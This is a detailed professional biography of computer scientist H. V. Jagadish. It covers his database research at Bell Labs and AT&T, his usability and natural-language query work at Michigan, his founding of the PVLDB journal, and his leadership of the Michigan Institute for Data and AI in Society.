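# H. V. Jagadish: a professional biography

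## From Stanford to Bell Labs and AT&T Labs, up to 1999

Hosagrahar Visvesvaraya Jagadish is a computer scientist who works on databases. He has been a professor at the University of Michigan since 1999 and became director of its data science institute in 2019. His work has ranged from chip design to the ethics of data, and he founded a journal that changed how database researchers review and publish their work.

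Most of his research concerns the relational database, a store of data organised as linked tables. Edgar F. Codd, a researcher at IBM, proposed the model in 1970. A bicycle maker might have a table named `contains`, with one row for each kind of part that goes directly into an assembly:

| assembly | part | quantity |
|---|---|---|
| bicycle | crank | 2 |
| bicycle | wheel | 2 |
| crank | pedal | 1 |
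| wheel | hub | 1 |
| wheel | rim | 1 |
| hub | axle | 1 |
| hub | bearing | 2 |

A second table, `prices`, could give the price of each part. A shared `part` column would link the two tables. The schema describes the tables, their columns and the links between them. A query is a precise request for data, usually written in SQL. Donald Chamberlin and Raymond Boyce developed SQL at IBM, as Frana (2001) records in *An Interview with Donald D. Chamberlin*. The query `SELECT part FROM contains WHERE assembly = 'wheel'` returns the hub and the rim. The user has to know the schema to write it, since typing `component` in place of `part` produces an error. Jagadish later made that burden on users a main subject of his research at Michigan.

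### Training as a hardware engineer

Jagadish earned his bachelor's degree at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, and his doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford, according to *Professor H.V. Jagadish*, a profile by the University of the People, an online university that he advises. His thesis was *Techniques for the Design of Parallel and Pipelined VLSI Systems for Numerical Computation*, and its main application was signal processing. VLSI, or very-large-scale integration, puts many thousands of transistors on one chip. Parallel designs have many processing units that compute at once, while in pipelined designs each unit passes its result to the next and immediately starts on new data.

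Accounts usually name Thomas Kailath, a Stanford engineer known for his work on signal processing, as Jagadish's adviser. They rely on Academic Tree's *Hosagrahar V. Jagadish*, an entry in a genealogy of researchers to which users contribute. dblp's bibliography, *H. V. Jagadish*, provides good circumstantial evidence by listing five papers he wrote with Kailath between 1984 and 1991, though students do publish with professors who are not their advisers. Academic Tree's date of 1986 for the doctorate is probably wrong, since the thesis dates from December 1985 and the University of Michigan's *H.V. Jagadish named Edgar F. Codd Distinguished University Professor of EECS* also gives 1985.

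That December he joined AT&T Bell Laboratories in Murray Hill, New Jersey, as a member of technical staff, the laboratory's title for its researchers. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, had good reason to care about data. By 1982 its computer centres held more than two trillion bytes on line, according to *Database Systems* (1982), an overview of its database work, and the uses were so varied that no single data management system had suited them all.

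### The move to databases

Jagadish's early papers at Bell Labs include two from 1987 on MARS, a programmable accelerator built from many processors, and one from 1988 on an "intelligent memory system", for which he and four colleagues later received a patent. He had not arrived as a database researcher, but his first two database papers also date from 1987, and for several years he published on both hardware and databases. Some papers combined the two subjects. In 1989 he and two members of the intelligent-memory group presented a memory-based engine for database transactions at a workshop on database machines, and as late as 1997 he co-wrote a paper on memory chips with added logic for fast databases.

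His first database problem was transitive closure. In the bicycle table, no single row links the bearing to the bicycle, so a program has to go from bearing to hub, from hub to wheel, and from wheel to bicycle to establish that one is part of the other. The transitive closure of the table is the full list of these pairs of part and whole, direct and indirect. Standard SQL could not follow a chain of unknown length until 1999, so in the 1980s this was an open problem for anyone storing parts lists, organisation charts or networks.

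One approach, the iterative one, works in rounds, finding the pairs one step apart, then those further apart, until a round turns up nothing new. The number of rounds depends on the length of the longest chain. In *Direct Algorithms for Computing the Transitive Closure of Database Relations* (1987), Agrawal and Jagadish proposed algorithms whose stopping point does not depend on chain length. The classic direct algorithm, which Stephen Warshall published in 1962, takes each item once as a possible go-between. If A contains K and K contains B, then A contains B. In Agrawal and Jagadish's simulations, the direct algorithms beat the best iterative ones in every case.

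Jagadish's training made this step easier. Warshall's procedure has nearly the same three nested loops as matrix multiplication, and Jagadish and Kailath were designing processor arrays for matrix multiplication in the same years. In a database, however, the table may be too large for main memory, and reading from disk is slow. Jagadish's earliest patent, *Method for computing transitive closure* (1990, with Agrawal), deals with this by bringing partitions of the data from disk into memory. Chip designers face a similar problem in keeping data close to the circuits that use it. Bell Labs evidently valued his work, since the University of Michigan's *Selected Accomplishments* lists an AT&T Bell Laboratories award for extraordinary contribution in both 1988 and 1989.

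### Numbering the parts of a bicycle

Once computed, the closure also has to be stored. Even the small table above yields 14 pairs, and in a deep hierarchy the pairs can vastly outnumber the parts. Agrawal, Borgida and Jagadish (1989), in *Efficient Management of Transitive Relationships in Large Data and Knowledge Bases*, showed how to store the same information in much less space. They intended the method for both databases and the knowledge bases of artificial intelligence, where a program may need to infer that a canary is an animal because it is a bird.

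The method numbers every part, and a part receives its number only after everything inside it has one. Start with the crank. The pedal inside it gets 1, and the crank gets 2. Next comes the wheel, and within the wheel, the hub. The axle gets 3, the bearing 4 and the hub 5. The rim gets 6, the wheel 7 and the whole bicycle 8. Each part then receives an interval, which runs from the lowest number anywhere inside it up to its own number:

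| part | number | interval | intervals if pedals also contain bearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedal | 1 | [1, 1] | [1, 1] and [4, 4] |
| crank | 2 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] and [4, 4] |
| axle | 3 | [3, 3] | [3, 3] |
| bearing | 4 | [4, 4] | [4, 4] |
| hub | 5 | [3, 5] | [3, 5] |
| rim | 6 | [6, 6] | [6, 6] |
| wheel | 7 | [3, 7] | [3, 7] |
| bicycle | 8 | [1, 8] | [1, 8] |

The bearing is part of the wheel because its interval, [4, 4], lies inside the wheel's interval, [3, 7]. The axle is not part of the crank, since [3, 3] lies outside [1, 2]. The test always works on a hierarchy of this shape because the contents of any assembly have consecutive numbers. To find out whether X is part of Y, the program need only check whether X's number falls within Y's interval. This takes the same short time however deep the hierarchy is, and the program stores only one interval per part, or eight intervals instead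 of 14 pairs.

The difficulty starts when a part belongs to several assemblies. Suppose the maker uses the same bearing in its pedals. The bearing was numbered 4 as part of the hub, and 4 is outside the pedal's interval, so the pedal needs a second interval, [4, 4]. Every assembly that contains the pedal also needs [4, 4] unless its own interval already includes 4. The crank therefore gains an interval, but the bicycle does not, because its interval is [1, 8]. Sharing the bearing adds two intervals, for a total of ten, compared with 16 pairs in the full closure.

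Queries also become a little slower, since the program must now search several intervals for the number. If it keeps them in order, the search time grows only with the logarithm of the number of parts, as Seufert, Anand and colleagues (2012) explain in *High-Performance Reachability Query Processing under Index Size Restrictions*. Space is the more serious problem. If many assemblies each draw a scattered selection from a common stock of parts, an assembly may need almost as many intervals as it has parts, and the saving mostly disappears. When several assemblies share a part, the total number of intervals depends on which of them supplies the part's number. Agrawal and colleagues proved that their way of choosing is optimal, but it can still leave a great many intervals.

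Later researchers kept the idea and worked on this weakness. Seufert and colleagues limit the size of the index and merge neighbouring intervals when it grows past that limit. The crank's [1, 2] and [4, 4] might become [1, 4], which wrongly includes the axle. A "no" from a merged interval is still reliable, because the interval covers everything that really is inside, but after a "yes" the program has to keep searching the graph. *Indexing Techniques for Graph Reachability Queries* (Zhang, Bonifati and Özsu, 2023) covers 33 techniques from four decades and traces one of the three main classes for ordinary graphs back to the 1989 paper, which by that measure is among Jagadish's most durable work at Bell Labs.

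### AT&T Labs and the telephone business

In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent Technologies, which kept the Bell Labs name and most of the staff. AT&T formed AT&T Labs from the researchers it retained. Jagadish stayed with AT&T, and from February 1996 to January 1999 he was division manager for database research at its laboratory in Florham Park, New Jersey. He was also programme chair of a conference on parallel and distributed information systems in 1991 and of SIGMOD, the annual conference of the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on data management, in 1996.

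Much of his work in these years was about using a summary in place of the full data. A database system must estimate how many rows a query will match before it can choose a fast way to run it. It usually does this with a histogram, which groups neighbouring values into a few buckets and stores only the average of each. The accuracy of the histogram depends heavily on where the bucket boundaries go. For example, if the counts 5, 5, 5, 5, 20, 20 are split into two buckets of equal width, the fourth 5 is grouped with the two 20s. The average of that bucket is 15, and its squared errors add up to 150. Moving the boundary one place to the right reduces the error to zero.

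With thousands of values nobody can try every set of boundaries. In *Optimal Histograms with Quality Guarantees* (1998), Jagadish and five co-authors showed how to find the best set by building it up from smaller cases. Write E(i, b) for the least possible error when b buckets cover the first i values, and S(j+1, i) for the error of a single bucket that holds values j+1 to i. The last bucket has to start somewhere, so

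E(i, b) = the minimum, over all j < i, of E(j, b−1) + S(j+1, i).

A program fills in a table of these values, starting with the smallest case. The running time grows as n² × b for n values and b buckets, which is practical for moderate n but slow for very large n.

In 1997, Jagadish, Flip Korn and Christos Faloutsos published a paper on data too large to store in full, such as every customer's daily calling volume. Ordinary compression saves space, but a program must then unpack a lot of data to read one figure. Their method instead finds a few typical calling patterns and describes each customer as a weighted mixture of them. For 100,000 customers and 365 days, the full table has 36.5 million entries. With ten patterns, it shrinks to about a million numbers, and a program can estimate any entry from ten weights and ten pattern values. Most of these estimates have a small error. Their patent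 on the method followed in 1999.

The influence of the telephone business on Jagadish's work is clearest in his patents. Of the 37 US patents he held by 2018, seven concern telephone billing, all shared with his colleague Inderpal Singh Mumick. They cover features including a single bill for a group of customers, bills with summary information, and budgets that customers set for themselves. These patents show where some research problems came from, though not whether AT&T ever offered the services. A budget is of little use unless the running total is current, and a telephone company cannot add up a customer's whole history again after every call. In 1995 Jagadish, Mumick and Abraham Silberschatz had published a paper on the general problem of keeping summaries up to date as new records stream in. A sum is easy to update by adding the new call to the old total, but a median is harder because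 the old median and the new call are not enough to determine the new median.

Jagadish also worked on messaging. He shares two patents on "declarative message addressing", in which the sender describes the recipients and the system works out who they are. Such an address is in effect a query against a directory, and in 1999 he and four co-authors published a paper on querying network directories. Two of those co-authors also share the addressing patents.

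Near the end of his time at AT&T, Jagadish and 15 other researchers wrote *The Asilomar Report on Database Research* (Bernstein, Brodie and colleagues, 1998). They praised the field's record in basic research and technology transfer but argued that its agenda had become too narrow and that database researchers should take on all the content of the Web. Jagadish left AT&T in January 1999 for a professorship at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. He stayed until August, a period he calls a "brief detour", and won an award for advising undergraduates. He moved to Michigan in September.

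## Database research and publishing reform at Michigan

Much of Jagadish's research at Michigan starts from a comparison with web search. In *CRA Board Member Highlight*, a short essay for the Computing Research Association, he asks why anyone can use Google when it is so difficult to get useful information from a structured database. He answers that a database needs an exact request, while people who type a few words into a search engine expect only rough matches and explore from there. A database can return a complete answer to a complex question, but a small mistake in the query can spoil it.

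Jagadish calls the subject "human-data interaction" and thinks it has had far less attention than human-computer interaction or data visualisation. His group has built tools that summarise a large schema, suggest how to finish a half-typed query, or work out a general rule from a few examples. The tools use the schema, the data and the log of earlier queries.

In *Making Database Systems Usable*, Jagadish, Chapman and colleagues (2007) argue that putting a search box on top of a database is not enough to make it usable, because people expect more of a database than of the web. When they look for flights, for example, they want to name exact dates and cities and get every matching flight and no others. A traveller who knows that planes fly from Detroit to Beijing will want an explanation if an airline's database shows none, whereas someone who misses a relevant web page will probably never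 know. People also want to store their own data, which a search engine does not let them do.

### Learning from biologists

The Michigan group first worked on data structures, algorithms and performance, and had not originally planned to work on usability. One of its main projects was Timber, a database for XML, a format that nests data inside labelled tags instead of spreading them over tables. The group wanted a demanding application to run on Timber and found one in biology. Jagadish's CV also lists him as senior scientific director of the National Center for Integrative Biomedical Informatics from 2005 to 2012.

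A biologist who wanted to know which proteins interact with a given protein might have had to visit half a dozen public databases and merge results that overlapped or contradicted each other. The group built MiMI (Michigan Molecular Interactions), which merged several of these databases and recorded where each item came from. Most of the biologists could not query it in XQuery, the query language for XML, so the researchers added forms, keyword search, an English-language interface and a visual query builder. Few people liked the query builder, which was often not much simpler than XQuery.

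The extra interfaces gave results that looked inconsistent to users. Typing "Wee1", the name of a protein, into the keyword search returned hundreds of results, while entering it in the query builder's "Molecule Name" field returned ten. Both answers were correct, because the keyword search covered every text field and the query builder searched only one. The biologists also added little data from their own experiments, because they would first have had to learn MiMI's schema and convert their results to fit it. Jagadish and colleagues concluded that better interfaces would not be enough.

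### Five kinds of pain

They sorted the difficulties into five "pain points" and illustrated them mainly with airline bookings, so that readers needed no biology.

"Painful relations" come from spreading one thing over several tables. Designers do this for good reasons. For example, if a city's name is in only one place, a correction there is enough. To a passenger, though, a flight is one thing, and even in a simplified airline database it takes up four tables. To put it back together, a query has to join them, which means matching rows in one table with rows in another. A search for flights from Detroit to Beijing needs two joins to the `airports` table, one for each end of the journey:

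```
SELECT f.flight_number
FROM flight_info f
JOIN airports a ON f.fid = a.id
JOIN airports b ON f.tid = b.id
WHERE a.city_name = 'Detroit'
  AND b.city_name = 'Beijing'
```

Here `fid` and `tid` identify the airports that the flight comes from and goes to, which few users would guess from the names.

Jagadish and colleagues use the term "painful options" for the difficulty that too much choice causes users. Each added option is one more for users to weigh, though computer scientists tend to think that a system that does A and B must be better than one that does only A. MiMI's users became confused and lost trust when they did not understand how its views differed. As an example of restraint, Jagadish and colleagues cited Apple's iPod, which attracted large numbers of buyers with very few features.

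"Unexpected pain" means getting a puzzling result with no explanation. Suppose an airline's list of cheap flights offers Los Angeles for $75, Boston for $100 and San Francisco for $400. The San Francisco fare may be listed because it is below the average for the coming month, but the traveller cannot tell. The remedy is provenance, a record of where each result came from and why it qualified.

"Unseen pain" arises because users have to write a whole query before they see what it does. On a digital map, people drag and zoom and see the effect at once. Most query interfaces are more like a map on which the user has to type in the coordinates of each new view.

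"Birthing pain" is the difficulty of starting a database. Jane, an imaginary user, can't design a schema on the first day for everything she will later want to record. She begins with a shopping list of items and quantities. After one trip to the shops, she wants to add prices and mark what was out of stock. Before Thanksgiving she makes a list of gifts and the friends who will get them, and after Christmas she makes another list, in which the friends are the givers.

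Jagadish and colleagues proposed adding a new layer to databases, a "presentation data model", so that users would not have to think about joins. It would sit on top of the physical layer, which deals with how the system stores data, and the logical layer of tables and columns, which already spares users those details. A traveller might work with a map, a biologist with a network of proteins, a manager with totals by month and region, and others with a single flat table like a spreadsheet. People would change the data directly in that view, and they could start storing data before they settled on a schema. Different views of the same data would have to agree, so a price limit in a list of hotels would also apply on the map.

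Such a layer is hard to build. If a user changes a flight's destination from Beijing to Shanghai in a flat table, the user may mean that the flight now goes to a different airport or that the airport's entry had the wrong city. These two corrections require changes to different tables. Jagadish and colleagues left such ambiguous updates as a research problem. The project's grant abstract on the grant-listing website Grantome describes the project as "high-risk, high-payoff".

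They argued more broadly that usability has to be part of the design from the start. They compared it with security. A firewall helps, but a system is secure only if its designers have thought about security in every part of it. Jagadish makes the same point on his university web page, with the example that a precise but very complex schema is of little use if most people cannot master it.

The 2007 paper's evidence for this is weaker than its argument. The paper is a research agenda that rests largely on one group's experience with one community of scientists, and it does not test the presentation layer. MiMI does support the narrower point that new interfaces can leave the underlying problems unsolved. The complaint was already old. *Making database systems usable* (2024), a blog post about the 2007 paper, points out that C. J. Date, a well-known writer on relational databases, gave a SIGMOD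 keynote on usability in 1983. Jagadish gave his own SIGMOD keynote in 2007.

### Asking questions in English

The most direct way to spare people from writing SQL is to let them ask questions in English. *NaLIX* (2005), by Li, Yang and Jagadish, presented such an interface for XML databases. The interface suggested how to rephrase questions it could not handle, but it could still misinterpret those it could. In 2014 Jagadish and Fei Li, another Michigan researcher, described a successor named NaLIR, which worked with relational databases and let users check how it had interpreted their questions. *Constructing an Interactive Natural Language Interface for Relational Databases* follows one example through most of the process: "Return authors who have more papers than Bob in VLDB after 2000."

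A standard parser first turns the sentence into a tree showing which words depend on which. Here it wrongly attaches "VLDB" to "Bob", as if VLDB described him.

NaLIR then matches the words to parts of the database. "Author" and "paper" match tables, "Bob" matches a value in the column of authors' names, and "more" becomes >. "VLDB" could mean either the VLDB conference or the *VLDB Journal*. NaLIR defaults to the conference but lists the alternatives, so the user can pick the journal instead.

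The next step repairs the tree. In the schema, conferences are linked more closely to publications than to authors' names, so a tree that attaches "VLDB" to "paper" scores higher than one that attaches it to "Bob". The user sees the few best trees as rough English sentences and can choose a different one.

The sentence also leaves out words, and taken literally it compares papers with a person. NaLIR adds the missing words so that the sentence compares two numbers of papers. It also limits Bob's count to VLDB papers after 2000, since that is the condition for everyone else. The user sees the expanded sentence and can cancel any wrong additions.

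From there the translation into SQL is mechanical. Each "number of" becomes a subquery, which is a query inside the main one. If a table named `writes` links authors to their papers, the result looks roughly like this:

```
SELECT author.name
FROM author,
  (SELECT writes.aid, COUNT(*) AS papers
   FROM writes, publication, conference
   WHERE writes.pid = publication.pid
     AND publication.cid = conference.cid
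     AND conference.name = 'VLDB'
     AND publication.year > 2000
   GROUP BY writes.aid) AS each_author,
  (SELECT COUNT(*) AS papers
   FROM author, writes, publication, conference
   WHERE author.name = 'Bob'
     AND author.aid = writes.aid
     AND writes.pid = publication.pid
     AND publication.cid = conference.cid
     AND conference.name = 'VLDB'
     AND publication.year > 2000) AS bob
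WHERE author.aid = each_author.aid
  AND each_author.papers > bob.papers
```

Few people without training could write this, but the only decisions that NaLIR leaves to the user are about what the question means.

Li and Jagadish tested the system on 14 people who knew keyword search but little SQL. The data came from Microsoft Academic Search, a website about research publications, and covered 2.45 million publications and 1.25 million authors. All the participants were fluent in English and Chinese. They received each task in Chinese and wrote their question in English, so that the wording of the task would not influence theirs. They had three minutes per task. Each person did one set of tasks with NaLIR's choices switched off, then one with the choices on, and finally one on the Microsoft website. The study used only questions that the website could answer. The table gives the number of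 tasks that participants completed correctly:

| tasks | NaLIR with choices | NaLIR without choices | website |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple | 34 of 34 | 26 of 32 | 20 of 33 |
| medium | 34 of 34 | 23 of 34 | 18 of 32 |
| hard | 20 of 30 | 15 of 32 | 18 of 33 |
| all | 88 of 98 | 64 of 98 | 56 of 98 |

With the choices off, participants noticed only seven of the failures. Most of the wrong answers they missed were totals and other aggregates, which nobody can check by looking at them. With the choices on, all ten failures were on hard tasks, where the correct tree was not always among the five offered. Successful hard tasks also took longer with the choices on, averaging 103 seconds instead of 51.

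The study was small, and because everyone used the systems in the same order, practice may explain part of the improvement. But failures in matching words to the database, which the lists of alternatives were meant to prevent, fell from 15 to none. The paper won the best paper award at the VLDB conference in 2015.

NaLIR's technology is now outdated. *DBPal* (Utama, Weir and colleagues, 2018) already used a neural network to translate questions into SQL. Today a large language model can often write the SQL directly from the question and a description of the schema, and if the query fails, the model can use the error message to try again. Errors of meaning are harder to catch. If the model picks the VLDB conference when the user meant the journal, the query still runs and the answer still looks reasonable, so there is still good reason to show people how the program interpreted their question.

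### Reforming peer review

Jagadish also worked on how database researchers publish. In 1999 he became editor-in-chief of SIGMOD's Digital Review, which he had set up to provide online reviews of published articles. According to his web page, he also edits the database section of the Computing Research Repository (CoRR), where researchers post unreviewed papers. Both efforts make publication depend less on a single committee's decision.

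That verdict matters a lot in computer science, where conferences have much of the importance that journals have in other fields. VLDB's *Call for Papers and Proposals* for 2008 shows the usual schedule. Authors had to submit by 14 March, heard the result on 24 May and had to send their final version by 13 June, for a conference in late August. Three weeks is enough time for small corrections but rarely for a new experiment, so reviewers who found a serious but fixable flaw had little choice but to reject the paper. The authors could then try the next conference.

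Jagadish's *The conference reviewing crisis and a proposed solution* (2008) argued that soaring submissions had led to a "downward spiral" in review quality and author satisfaction. Resubmission probably feeds the spiral, because hurried reviewers mistakenly reject more good papers, whose resubmission leaves the next reviewers even less time. The same issue of SIGMOD Record, the group's newsletter, also carried a report on a panel that had asked whether the review process was flawed. According to SIGMOD Record, Jagadish's article has been downloaded 2,766 times and the panel report 678 times.

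VLDB and SIGMOD already had a partial remedy, an agreement that let some rejected papers "roll over" to the other conference after revision. ACM SIGMOD told authors whose papers came from VLDB 2007 this way to add three to five pages answering every suggestion from the earlier reviewers.

Jagadish wanted to go further, with a journal for short, conference-style papers and quick decisions, which his article called the *Journal of Data Management Research*. The journal that became established was the Proceedings of the VLDB Endowment (PVLDB), which belongs to the foundation behind the VLDB conference. Its first volume appeared in 2008, and Jagadish was editor-in-chief until 2014. By his own account, he has published more papers in VLDB than anyone else.

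Authors can submit to PVLDB every month instead of once a year. Reviewers can accept a paper, reject it, or ask for a revision and review it again. According to the VLDB Endowment, every accepted paper goes into the next available issue, and its authors are offered a slot to present it at the conference. The NaLIR paper was published this way in September 2014 and presented in Hawaii about a year later. Two editors-in-chief now run each volume with 10 to 12 senior scientists and a review board of 100 to 200 people, according to the VLDB Endowment's *Organization*.

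Many computer scientists preferred conferences because journals were slow, so speed was one objection to any such plan. The VLDB Endowment's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* said that PVLDB aimed to be faster than both conferences and journals. The Endowment also addressed possible doubts about whether PVLDB was a real journal, saying that it was fully refereed and had an ISSN, the serial number that identifies a periodical, and that authors could list their papers as journal publications. The Endowment wanted to bring database publishing into line with publishing in other sciences, but conceded that the process would need some "fine tuning".

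Other conferences took up parts of the model. By 2018 SIGMOD was also inviting revisions, and its acceptance rate rose significantly in the round where it offered them more freely. *A Revised Publication Model for ECML PKDD* (2012), a plan for a European conference on machine learning and data mining, proposed a journal track that it described as similar to the VLDB model. The planners kept the ordinary conference track as well because they thought moving every paper into a journal was too big a step. In his CV, Jagadish credits PVLDB with a significant impact in many areas of computer science, and these examples support this claim for at least two.

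Poor reviewing persisted after the reform. At SIGMOD in 2018, the organisers judged 20 to 25 per cent of reviews unacceptably shallow, although they had kept the workload light and nearly always gave reviewers papers they had asked for. Another drawback is that frequent deadlines and rounds of revision keep reviewing going for most of the year. More recently, terse and dismissive reviews have become more common at database conferences, and reviewers have shown signs of fatigue.

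Jagadish received SIGMOD's Contributions Award in 2013. Winslett and Braganholo (2016) interviewed him in *H V Jagadish Speaks Out on PVLDB, CoRR and Data-driven Research*, part of a *SIGMOD Record* series on leading database researchers. He has since become an interviewer for the series. Jagadish and Braganholo (2025) interviewed Themis Palpanas, one of the two editors-in-chief of PVLDB's 2024/2025 volume, in *Themis Palpanas Speaks Out on Work, Collaborations, and Enjoying Life Opportunities*.

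## Leading data science at Michigan, national roles and honours

Data science uses statistics, machine learning and other computing methods to draw conclusions from large and often messy datasets. Jagadish came to it through administrative work as well as research. He directed Michigan's software systems laboratory from 2007 to 2014, served on a university panel on research data strategy in 2010 and 2011, and helped start degree programmes in data science.

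He also coordinated a white paper in which American researchers described the open problems of "big data". A version titled *Big Data and Its Technical Challenges* appeared in July 2014 in *Communications of the ACM*, the Association for Computing Machinery's magazine. Jagadish and six co-authors argued that getting value from data requires collecting it, extracting and cleaning the useful part, combining that with other data, analysing it, and interpreting the results. They argued that most discussions covered only one or two of these steps.

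Suppose a city wants to decide where its ambulances should wait between calls. Its traffic sensors may produce more readings than it can store, so it has to choose which to keep. Someone has to notice that a sensor reporting no cars at rush hour is probably broken. The emergency calls come with street addresses and the sensors with map coordinates, so a program has to match the two. All this has to happen before a statistical model can predict where the next calls will come from, and a better model would not help if a broken sensor had made a busy road look empty. To decide whether to trust the prediction, officials also need to know what data and assumptions it rests on.

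Size is only one of the difficulties that affect every step. Data also come in many forms, have gaps and errors, and may be private or needed immediately. The article mostly describes problems and offers few solutions, but it helps explain why a database researcher would end up leading a data science institute. Four of the five steps are largely about managing data or making results understandable, and Jagadish's group had faced most of them when it merged protein databases for biologists.

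### The institute

According to the Michigan Institute for Data Science (MIDAS), Jagadish helped initiate an earlier plan for data science at Michigan. The university founded MIDAS in 2015 as part of a wider Data Science Initiative, with support from all the academic units, the Institute for Social Research, the provost's office and the Office of the Vice President for Research. Its first directors were Brian Athey and Alfred Hero. Jagadish held the title of distinguished scientist there before he became director.

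MIDAS develops methods in data science and artificial intelligence and helps researchers in other fields use them. It is part of the Office of the Vice President for Research, according to the University of Michigan job advertisement *Assistant Director*, so it does not belong to any one school. Its affiliated faculty come from every school and college on the main Ann Arbor campus and from the Dearborn and Flint campuses. The management committee listed in MIDAS's *Governance and Advisory Boards* includes a nuclear engineer, a cardiologist, a statistician and a professor of South Asian literature.

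Much of the institute's influence comes from small grants that let researchers try an idea before applying for larger sums elsewhere. In 2025 it gave nearly $865,000 to 14 teams, according to MIDAS's *2025 Annual Highlights*. Microsoft and two of the university's health research institutes helped fund the round. The projects included one on predicting disease with methods from materials science and another on when people should rely on generative AI.

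MIDAS also brings together people who would not normally work together. In one project, Sophia Brueckner, Kerby Shedden, Jing Liu and staff of the university's art museum used AI to examine all 24,000 pieces in the museum's collection to see how 150 years of art had represented the people of the United States. In another, which the National Science Foundation funded, university researchers, Detroit city officials and Microsoft engineers held workshops to choose problems that mattered to the city. They then built prototypes at a hackathon, including chatbots for city services and a tool for analysing policy on flood and erosion risk.

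Outside funders pay for several of the larger programmes. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, supports postdoctoral researchers, and the National Institutes of Health funds training in biomedical research. Rocket Companies, a Detroit mortgage and financial technology business, sponsored a fellow who worked on ethical AI.

### What changed during his term

Jagadish became director on 15 February 2019, after Athey and Hero finished their terms in December 2018. He said he wanted to extend the institute's work to more fields, including the humanities and social sciences, and to strengthen its partnerships with industry.

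The institute grew quickly, mostly while he was director. MIDAS had 200 affiliated faculty members in 2016 and reported "more than 200" when it announced his appointment. There were over 420 by August 2022, according to the University of Michigan, and more than 675 by December 2025. These figures count everyone who has joined and do not show how much each member does with the institute.

MIDAS announced its first postdoctoral fellows, seven Michigan Data Science Fellows, in August 2019, according to The University Record's *Michigan Institute for Data and AI in Science*. Jagadish had taken over only six months earlier, so his predecessors may have done some of the planning. In October 2022, the university announced more than $10 million from Schmidt Futures, another of the Schmidts' ventures, for a much larger programme to train 60 fellows over six years. These fellows apply AI to science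 and engineering, and each has one mentor for AI and one for the science. Varney's *Announcing the 2026 cohort of postdoctoral fellows* describes, for example, an ecologist who wants to monitor coastal fisheries and whose mentors are a roboticist and another ecologist.

By December 2025 MIDAS had 49 postdocs. That total may include 17 "postdoc affiliates", who work in other departments and take part in the institute's events and training. If it does, the number of full fellows has grown less than the comparison with 2019 suggests. The institute also began a fellowship for faculty from African universities, who spend a year at Michigan and then continue their projects at home for a second year. The first seven arrived in July 2025.

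MIDAS won a $2.3 million grant in September 2023 for a national programme on rigour and reproducibility in biomedical research. A result is reproducible if other researchers can get it again from the same data and methods. The programme offers week-long summer courses and a year of mentoring to biomedical faculty and research staff from across the country. It builds on competitions the institute held in 2020 and 2021, which rewarded Michigan researchers for documenting complex projects well enough for others to repeat them.

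MIDAS also expanded its work with industry. It runs a centre for AI in drug discovery with about a dozen companies and funding from the National Science Foundation. MIDAS dates the centre to 2021 in its ten-year report, but the university did not announce the grant until August 2022.

The largest figures in the ten-year report are harder to interpret. Since 2016, MIDAS has put nearly $14 million into 113 projects, an average of about $124,000 each. It also says it has helped Michigan teams win more than $239 million from outside funders for 235 projects. The seed money can't account for all of this outside funding, which is about 17 times as large. The second group has twice as many projects as the first, so many of them must have had some other kind of help, and some of the teams would have won grants without MIDAS. Both totals start in 2016, three years before Jagadish became director.

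The institute also changed its name during his term. The University Record still called it the Michigan Institute for Data Science in September 2023, but by June 2024 it had become the Michigan Institute for Data and AI in Society, keeping the initials MIDAS. Jing Liu, the executive director, explains in the ten-year report that the university had recognised AI as central to the institute's mission and wanted to acknowledge that data science and AI are important to society as well as to research.

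### How much of this was his doing

The institute moved in the directions that Jagadish had announced. It now has projects in comparative literature and social policy, and works with more companies. In 2021 MIDAS led a group of universities in a project on data equity, which Jagadish was already studying. They planned a national institute that would let researchers use sensitive data while guarding against misuse.

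But other people deserve much of the credit. Liu joined MIDAS about two years before Jagadish became director, as senior scientist and leader of industry partnerships. She led the Detroit project with Microsoft, and as executive director she is responsible for training, research support and outside partnerships, according to MIDAS's *Jing Liu*. Rocket Companies had worked with MIDAS since the institute was founded. Before 2019, MIDAS had already funded projects in health, transport, education, the social sciences and the arts.

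Interest in AI was also rising everywhere, and a university institute offering grants and training in it would probably have grown under any competent director. The number of affiliates has kept rising since Jagadish went on leave, to more than 750 according to MIDAS's *Our Mission*. It is fair to say he led MIDAS through most of its expansion, but there is no good way to tell how much smaller it would have been without him.

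### Who leads MIDAS now

Jagadish stopped running the institute in the second half of 2025 because he was on sabbatical. The University of Michigan College of Engineering's *Sabbaticals 2025-2026* (2025) lists him for the whole academic year. Brad Orr, a physicist and associate vice president for research, became acting director. MIDAS's highlights for 2025, published that December, still listed Jagadish as "Director (on leave)", which suggests the university expected him to return.

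His status has since become less clear. In the ten-year report, Liu calls him the "most recent Director", but Jagadish was still using the title on his own web page in June 2026. Two months later, *Bradford Orr*, from the University of Michigan Office of the Vice President for Research, still listed Orr as interim director, so Orr was in charge as the sabbatical year ended, with Liu as executive director. The university does not seem to have announced a permanent successor or a formal end to Jagadish's directorship. Jagadish is still involved in at least one of the institute's programmes, as the host of a computer scientist in the 2026 group of African faculty fellows.

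### National roles

Jagadish served the wider profession well before he led MIDAS. He was on the board of the VLDB Endowment from 2004 to 2010, and during that time it launched the journal he had proposed. From 2009 to 2018 he was on the board of the Computing Research Association, which represents university computing departments and research laboratories in North America. He also co-wrote a report for the association on computing research and data science.

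Since 2021 he has chaired the governing board of the Academic Data Science Alliance, a network for people who work in data science at universities. The alliance gives institutes like MIDAS a place to compare solutions to shared problems, such as how to support researchers whose work crosses departments.

He has also advised on official statistics through the National Academies, which give independent scientific advice to the United States government. He served on a panel on transparency and reproducibility in federal statistics, and by 2022 he had joined another on data governance, the rules for who may use data and how. In January 2024 he joined the Committee on National Statistics, the Academies' standing committee on the subject. This work is close to his research on provenance. A government that publishes an unemployment rate, for instance, should be able to show which survey answers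 it used and how statisticians adjusted them.

Serving on a National Academies panel does not make someone an elected member of an academy, and there is no good evidence that Jagadish is a member of the National Academy of Engineering. He does not mention membership on his web page, and the university did not mention it in its long 2022 notice about him. He was also not among the three Michigan professors whose election The University Record (2026) reported in February 2026.

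### Honours

Jagadish has received major honours for both research and service:

| year | honour | what it recognises |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery | achievement in computing |
| 2008 | David E. Liddle Award, University of Michigan | research |
| 2011 | Herbert Kopf Award, University of Michigan | service |
| 2013 | SIGMOD Contributions Award | service to the database field |
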